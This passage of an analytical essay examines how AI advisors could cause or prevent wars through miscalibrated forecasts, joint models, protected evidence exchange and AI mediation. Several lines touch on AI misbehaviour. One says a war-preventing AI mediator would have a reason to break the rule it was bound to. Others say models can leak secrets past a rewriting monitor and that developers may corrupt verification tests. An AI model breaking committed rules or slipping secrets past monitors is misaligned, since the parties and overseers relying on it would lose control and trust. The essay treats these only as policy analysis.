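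| Weaker side's view of its own advisor | Its view of the rival's advisor | Its estimate of its own chance |
|---|---|---|
| Right 60% of the time | Right 90% of the time | 4% |
| 90% | 90% | 20% |
| 60% | Rival is bluffing, so its claim counts for nothing | 27% |
| 90% | 60% | 60% |
| 90% | Rival is bluffing, so its claim counts for nothing | 69% |

If both governments rate the advisors correctly, the weaker side puts its chance of winning at 4% and the stronger side puts its own at 96%. They can then reach a settlement, though its terms are worse for the weaker side than if neither had consulted an advisor. So an inferior advisor is no more a cause of war than an inferior army, as long as the weaker side knows its advisor is inferior.

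A well-calibrated advisor could help. If it had little information about the enemy and accounted for that, its estimate would be close to the 20% that its government started with. The danger comes from an advisor that is less accurate and does not account for its lower accuracy.

A better advisor is easy to recognise from a record of results. A beginner who cannot follow a chess grandmaster's reasoning can still see who wins the games. Governments have no such record for wars. The weaker side could ask its advisor to examine the rival's reasoning, but the same flaws that led to its own bad forecast might make the rival's look wrong. No experiment seems to have tested whether a less capable model can recognise better advice about a war. In Kaddour and colleagues' software study, models inspecting a failed repair often judged that it would work, which gives some reason to doubt that they could.

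The weaker side may also dismiss the rival's confidence as a bluff. The rival could prove it was not bluffing by revealing a weakness that its advisor had found in the weaker side's defences, but the weaker side would then fix it. Even costly signals can fail, as when Saddam refused to leave Kuwait despite half a million soldiers on his border.

A more tempting mistake is to ask the advisor how to win instead of whether the state would win. A leader who knows that an ordinary campaign would fail has reason to look for an unusual one, and an AI can draft dozens. Suppose it rates ten plans that each have a 20% chance of success, and its ratings are typically off by about 15 percentage points in either direction. On average, the highest-rated plan will appear to have about a 43% chance. If the stronger side puts its own chance at 80% and war would cost each side a tenth of the prize, the 43%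 estimate is just high enough to rule out a settlement.

Weaker sides sometimes win with clever plans. Frederick the Great's 30,000 Prussians beat 80,000 Austrians at Leuthen in 1757, and the guerrillas Arreguín-Toft studied won by refusing to fight on the enemy's terms. But he argues that every strategy has an ideal counter-strategy, and that a side which can predict its opponent's plan greatly improves its chances. A stronger side with a better AI advisor would be more likely to predict the weaker side's plan. The weaker side should therefore trust a clever plan less when its rival has the better AI, though its own advisor may not make that adjustment.

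On this evidence, a weaker side is most likely to yield when the imbalance is plain without an AI's help and the terms on offer are bearable. It is most likely to attack when victory depends on something its leaders cannot measure, such as the enemy's resolve or the effect of a surprise, because a confident advisor can then most easily mislead them. Japan's example suggests that even recognising good advice may not prevent war. A government that correctly saw its rival's advisor pulling ahead of its own could conclude, as Nagano did about American shipbuilding, that its chances would only get worse and that it should fight soon.

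## Whether AI advisors could bring rivals' estimates together

When two governments' advisors both predict victory, at least one of them is wrong, and comparing their evidence might show which. Some writers hope that advanced AI will let rival states make such comparisons.

### The hopeful case

The most ambitious proposal comes from *Freeing Thucydides*, a post that describes itself as speculative. It proposes that AI systems could enforce promises between rival states, which otherwise have no enforcer. The systems would receive and check each side's secrets, work out a settlement that both sides prefer to fighting, and then enforce it, perhaps by controlling weapons under fixed rules. Unlike better forecasts alone, this would address commitment problems as well as private information.

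The rivals' AIs might build such an enforcer by inspecting each other's weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves), holding them in joint custody or training a successor together. The post concedes that weights do not show how a model will act, that one side could sabotage the successor, and that every method of checking must itself be checked. But it argues that a deal only has to look better than the alternative, which might be war or falling hopelessly behind within months, and that leaders would trust the AIs because the AIs would already be running much of their armies and economies. One reader replied that higher stakes might instead make leaders so afraid of losing that they fight.

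Sarah Kreps makes a more modest argument in her chapter of the collection she produced with colleagues. She thinks that most crises escalate because rivals misread each other's signals and intentions, and that an AI able to reason and plan across many fields could reduce those errors. Under her proposal, governments and companies would keep their own simulation systems and their secrets but adopt common rules for assumptions, tests and the format of results. If one side were considering a blockade, for example, both could forecast how the other side would interpret it and what might follow. Kreps assumes that each government can see roughly how far the other's AI has progressed. She admits that common systems could compound flawed assumptions, especially if governments treated their output as neutral truth.

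Goldhaber, in *Wise AI Advisors at the Hinge of History*, sets three conditions for AI advisors: people must trust them, they must earn that trust by using reliable methods to find the truth, and they must share enough of those methods for each to rely on another's reasoning. His main concern is a runaway acceleration of AI progress, but in one of his scenarios every government takes such advice and so understands its strategic situation. He suggests that good reasoning might produce shared reasoning by itself, as in Aumann's theorem, but keeps them as separate conditions because real advisors are not perfectly rational. He also doubts whether anyone could check that the advice was wise, and worries that advisors might just entrench what each user already believes.

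### Trusting only one's own advisor

All three proposals need leaders to believe the AIs, but that is dangerous if each leader believes only their own side's advisor. Suppose two evenly matched states, A and B, each have an advisor that predicts victory for its own side. They also consult a joint model, which predicts that A would win, and the three systems' errors are independent. If each leader thinks their own advisor is right 90% of the time and the joint model 60%, A's leader will put A's chance of winning at 93% and B's leader will put B's at 86%. These estimates add up to 179%, hardly better than the 180% without the joint model.

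If the leaders reverse those ratings, A's estimate is still 93% but B's falls to 14%. The sum is then about 107%, and the two sides can settle if the combined costs of war are a fifth of the prize. So a joint model has to replace the national advisors as the source leaders trust most, because adding one more opinion achieves little. That will be hard. *Freeing Thucydides* expects daily use to build trust, but it would build trust in each side's own systems first.

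### Consulting the same model

Two governments could ask the same model who would win, but this guarantees consistent answers only if the model sees the same evidence and the same question both times. If it reads each government's secret files when advising that government, it can predict victory for each. In Prasad and Nguyen's study, debating models were overconfident even when they faced identical copies of themselves.

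An AI advisor's estimate can also depend on how the question is worded. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) put 568 yes-or-no forecasting questions to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. On average, the models overestimated the chance of "yes" by 7 to 14 percentage points. Caution could explain some of this, since a forecaster who stays near 50% will overestimate "yes" if most of the answers are "no". If two evenly matched governments each asked a model whether they would win, and the model overestimated "yes" by 11 points, each would get an estimate of 61%, and the two estimates would add up to 122%. The governments could prevent this by asking the model to divide 100% between the two sides.

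If both leaders give the same model the same evidence and ask it the same question, their estimated chances of winning add up to 100%, even if the model is inaccurate. In the earlier illustration, each leader had a separate advisor that was right 60% of the time, the leaders believed their advisors were right 90% of the time, and 24% of crises ended in war. If both leaders relied on one such model instead, no crises would end in war, although the model would still name the wrong winner in 40% of them.

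Identical errors therefore remove the disagreement but leave the estimate wrong, which may give one side a worse settlement. Suppose both sides use a model that puts A's chance of winning at 80% when the true figure is 50%, and each side would lose the equivalent of a tenth of the prize by fighting. They avoid war, but B gets at most 0.3 of the prize, when it would have received at least 0.4 with an accurate model.

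Different models already share many errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues studied more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had chosen at random. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when different companies had made them. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a higher figure, 87%, and found that a majority vote of 15 models was less accurate (84%) than the best single model (90.5%).

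Forecasts show a similar pattern. The errors of Spiro's three models had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters in earlier research. Some correlation is unavoidable, because an unforeseeable event pushes every forecaster's error in the same direction. Spiro's models are old, but Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, also found that GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Kimi K2.5 made similar forecasts on 113 questions about world events, though Grok 4's forecasts differed more.

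Rivals with separate advisors might therefore receive contradictory forecasts less often than the illustration assumes. If the two advisors gave identical answers in three-quarters of crises and erred independently in the rest, both would predict victory for their own side in 6% of crises instead of 24%. But these studies did not give the models different secret files or governments to serve, and either could make the advisors' estimates diverge. When the advisors do agree, their agreement is weak evidence that they are right.

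The two governments could also test a common model together before any crisis. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, points to the Group of Scientific Experts, which spent two decades developing and testing methods that later went into the verification system of the nuclear test-ban treaty. A model would be obsolete long before two decades had passed, so the testing would have to be much faster. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns against relying on current tests to verify what a model will do, partly because the model's developers may corrupt the tests. A joint test could show both governments that the model treats them alike, but wars are too rare for it to show how often the model predicts the right winner.

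### Exchanging evidence under protection

A joint assessment that uses both sides' secrets must keep each side from seeing the other's. Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues (2025), in *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference for Problems Currently Infeasible*, propose using an AI model as the go-between. Their first example is an old puzzle in which two millionaires want to know who is richer without revealing their wealth. The millionaires agree on a model, its exact instructions, the permitted inputs and the permitted answers, such as "first" or "second". The model must not retain anything it reads. Two governments could submit their readiness reports and war plans in the same way and receive a single estimate, or a yes or no on whether a proposed settlement is better than war for both.

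Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, built a prototype for tasks such as answering questions about a confidential document. The model runs in a protected part of a chip, which shields the data from the rest of the computer and can prove which program is running. They found that a model can still reveal secrets in its answers, so they trained it to resist doing so and added a monitor that rewrites suspicious answers. Purely cryptographic methods would avoid the need to trust the chip, but those in use take hundreds of seconds to produce each word or part of a word, so a one-page answer could take more than a day.

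Both governments would have to trust the chip's manufacturer. Duddu and He assume they do, and their design does not defend against attacks that infer secrets from signals such as a chip's timing or power use. *If you can't trust then verify*, a post on checking rivals' AI, argues that rivals probably can't obtain chips they both trust, though they can agree to physical inspections.

A harder problem is that the chip can prove which program ran, but not that the files were accurate, and a weak state has a strong motive to lie about its army. Physical measurements can settle some claims. Under a 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, for example, inspectors used a neutron detector to tell a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked the same from outside. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that there is no comparable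 test for AI systems. There is none for a nation's resolve either. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) predicts that as AI systems improve, motives for secrecy will limit what they tell each other more than technical constraints will.

Even a single number can reveal a secret. If A's own files suggest a 60% chance of victory and the joint assessment says 40%, A learns that B is hiding something that lowers A's chances by 20 points. In 1950, such a number might have led the United States to send aircraft to search North Korea for the Chinese soldiers hidden there. China would therefore have refused to take part, or left the soldiers out of its files. A yes-or-no answer reveals less, but A could work out the number by repeating the question with slightly different terms. The two sides would therefore also have to limit how often they asked.

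### Letting a third party assess

A neutral mediator could use what each side says without passing it on to the other. Hörner, Morelli and Squintani (2015), in *Mediation and Peace*, show mathematically that a mediator who can only make recommendations can be as effective as an arbitrator who can enforce them, but only if the mediator hears each side in confidence. Direct talks between the two sides cannot do as well.

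An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose 60% of states are strong and 40% are weak, and each knows only its own strength. A strong state beats a weak one 80% of the time, two equals have even chances, and war costs each side a tenth of the prize. Two strong states each put their chance of winning at 62%. Their estimates add up to 124%, so they fight, and 36% of crises end in war. A mediator can cut this to 20% by asking each side how strong it is and following three rules:

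- If both say they are weak, recommend an equal split.
- If one says it is strong and the other weak, recommend 0.7 of the prize for the strong state two-thirds of the time, and an equal split the rest of the time.
- If both say they are strong, recommend an equal split in four cases out of nine. In the other five, walk away and let them fight.

A strong state that is advised to accept an equal split does not know whether its rival is weak. The rival has a two-thirds chance of being strong, so war is worth 0.5 of the prize on average, the same as the split, and the state has no reason to refuse. A weak state has no reason to lie about its strength, because it averages 0.42 of the prize either way. If it posed as strong, it would get more from weak rivals but would sometimes have to fight a strong one.

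The mediator must therefore be willing to let some wars happen, as Hörner and colleagues find for the best arbitrator. An AI built to prevent war would have a reason to break the third rule whenever it met two strong states, and weak states would lie if they expected this. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) describes a similar problem in a game where a well-informed AI leaves a defender worse off than having no AI, because the AI has a reason to reveal what it knows and cannot credibly promise to stay silent. Binding the AI to a rule in advance solves the problem in that game. In a real crisis, both governments would also have to believe that nobody could change the rule.

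Two rivals might prefer a model that they run together to one that a neutral body runs for them, since rivals seldom give outsiders such a role. In *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari (2026) examined 33 arms control treaties and found that in treaties between two parties, the parties inspect each other 95% of the time. For example, American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory for 13 years while Soviet inspectors watched a plant in Utah.

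An AI mediator could also help by finding better deals. *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (2026) reports that AI mediators suggested trade-offs about five times as often as human ones did. Trading fishing rights for a border post, for example, might leave both sides better off than any division of the border. But the disputes in the paper were between buyers and sellers, who could not go to war if the talks failed.

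### When openness makes war more likely

Exchanging information honestly can also be dangerous. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that monitoring has to reveal enough to reassure one side without helping it attack the other. After the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq obstructed the most intrusive weapons inspections even though it had nothing to hide, because it thought the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The inspections therefore never reassured the world, which contributed to the war in 2003. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have exposed its military weaknesses. Estimating who would win a war requires far more information than counting banned weapons, so sharing that information would probably be more dangerous.

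AI could help inspectors learn more from less access, but Daley points out that the same analysis can uncover other secrets. For instance, records of how a country uses its computer chips might also reveal how quickly it could mobilise them in a crisis. The inspected side also has to consider what future systems might extract from stored data. It may therefore share less, and its rival may demand more information because it is now less certain.

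An accurate assessment can also frighten a government into attacking. Suppose a joint model shows that A's chance of winning a war will soon collapse. The rivals now agree on the odds, but A has a motive to fight before its position worsens. If neither side had noticed the shift, A might have stayed at peace. Discovering that a rival's AI programme is much further ahead than expected could provoke the same reaction. The enforcement that *Freeing Thucydides* imagines would remove this motive.

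### Making each advisor argue the rival's case

A government doesn't need anyone else's consent to require its AI advisor to make the best case that the rival would win and to explain why the rival disagrees with the advisor's estimate. The advisor would use its usual files and whatever is known about the rival to list things the rival might know, with a probability for each.

Suppose two evenly matched states each have a secret weapon that adds 25 points to their chance of winning. Each leader would have a 75% chance against a rival without such a weapon and a 50% chance against a rival with one. If past experience suggests that a third of rivals have one, each leader estimates a 67% chance of winning, and the two estimates add up to 133%. Each then rejects the other's offer. If each leader's AI advisor points out that a rival with a secret weapon is three times as likely to reject an offer,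 the estimated chance that the rival has one rises from a third to 60%, and each leader's estimate of winning falls to 60%. If war would cost each side a tenth of the prize, an even split is now just acceptable to both. If only one leader makes the correction, the estimates still add up to 127% and no settlement is possible.

The exercise can backfire if the advisor explains away the rival's confidence. For example, it might say that the rival is bluffing or has a worse advisor, which would make the leader surer than before. Officials could guard against this by asking what the rival would have to know for its confidence to be justified, and how likely that is. Nobody appears to have tested this with leaders or officials. The nearest evidence comes from Kaddour and colleagues, whose instruction to look for faults had mixed results.

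### Giving leaders ranges and track records

An advisor's report could give a range instead of a single figure, along with the number of wars the advisor has forecast and how many it got right. Both numbers would be zero for almost any current advisor, which is worth stating at the top of the report. Friedman's two-minute lesson made officials somewhat less overconfident, so even a short warning might help. But no study seems to have tested how leaders use ranges or track records when deciding on war.

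Leaders could still pick the part of the range they like. Suppose two evenly matched rivals are each told that their chance of winning is between 45% and 75%. If both rely on the midpoint, their estimates add up to 120%. If both remember only the top, the estimates add up to 150%, and a settlement is possible only if the combined costs of war are at least half the value of the prize.

A range can also be too narrow. If a staff asks five similar models and gets answers between 65% and 70%, the leader may think the estimate is precise, but the models may be making the same mistake. In Aitchison and colleagues' study, the best team of five forecasts drew on four different models. Removing Grok 4 would have reduced the team's accuracy most, even though it was the third most accurate model by itself, because its forecasts differed more from the others. To get a range that reflects the real uncertainty,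 a staff should therefore include accurate models that often disagree.

### What could work if accuracy stays unknown

A shared forecast could prevent war even if it were no more accurate than a coin toss, provided that both leaders believed it. But a leader who cannot check the model has little reason to accept a forecast that would require a large concession, and can turn to a national advisor for a more welcome one. Leaders will accept the model most easily when its forecast is close to what both sides already thought, which is when they need it least. The mediator in the example has an advantage because it relies on what the two sides report about their own strength, so they would have to trust its rules and secrecy more than its skill at forecasting war.

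Both arrangements require an agreement between rivals, and Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, saw little sign in June of any AI arms control agreement. Arguing the rival's case and reporting an honest record need no agreement. They can work even if nobody knows how accurate the advisor is, because they lower the leader's confidence in it. In the earlier illustration, lowering that confidence was enough to prevent every war. But a leader who doubts every forecast will also doubt a correct warning of defeat. A government could reduce that risk by demanding much stronger evidence for a prediction of victory than for a warning.
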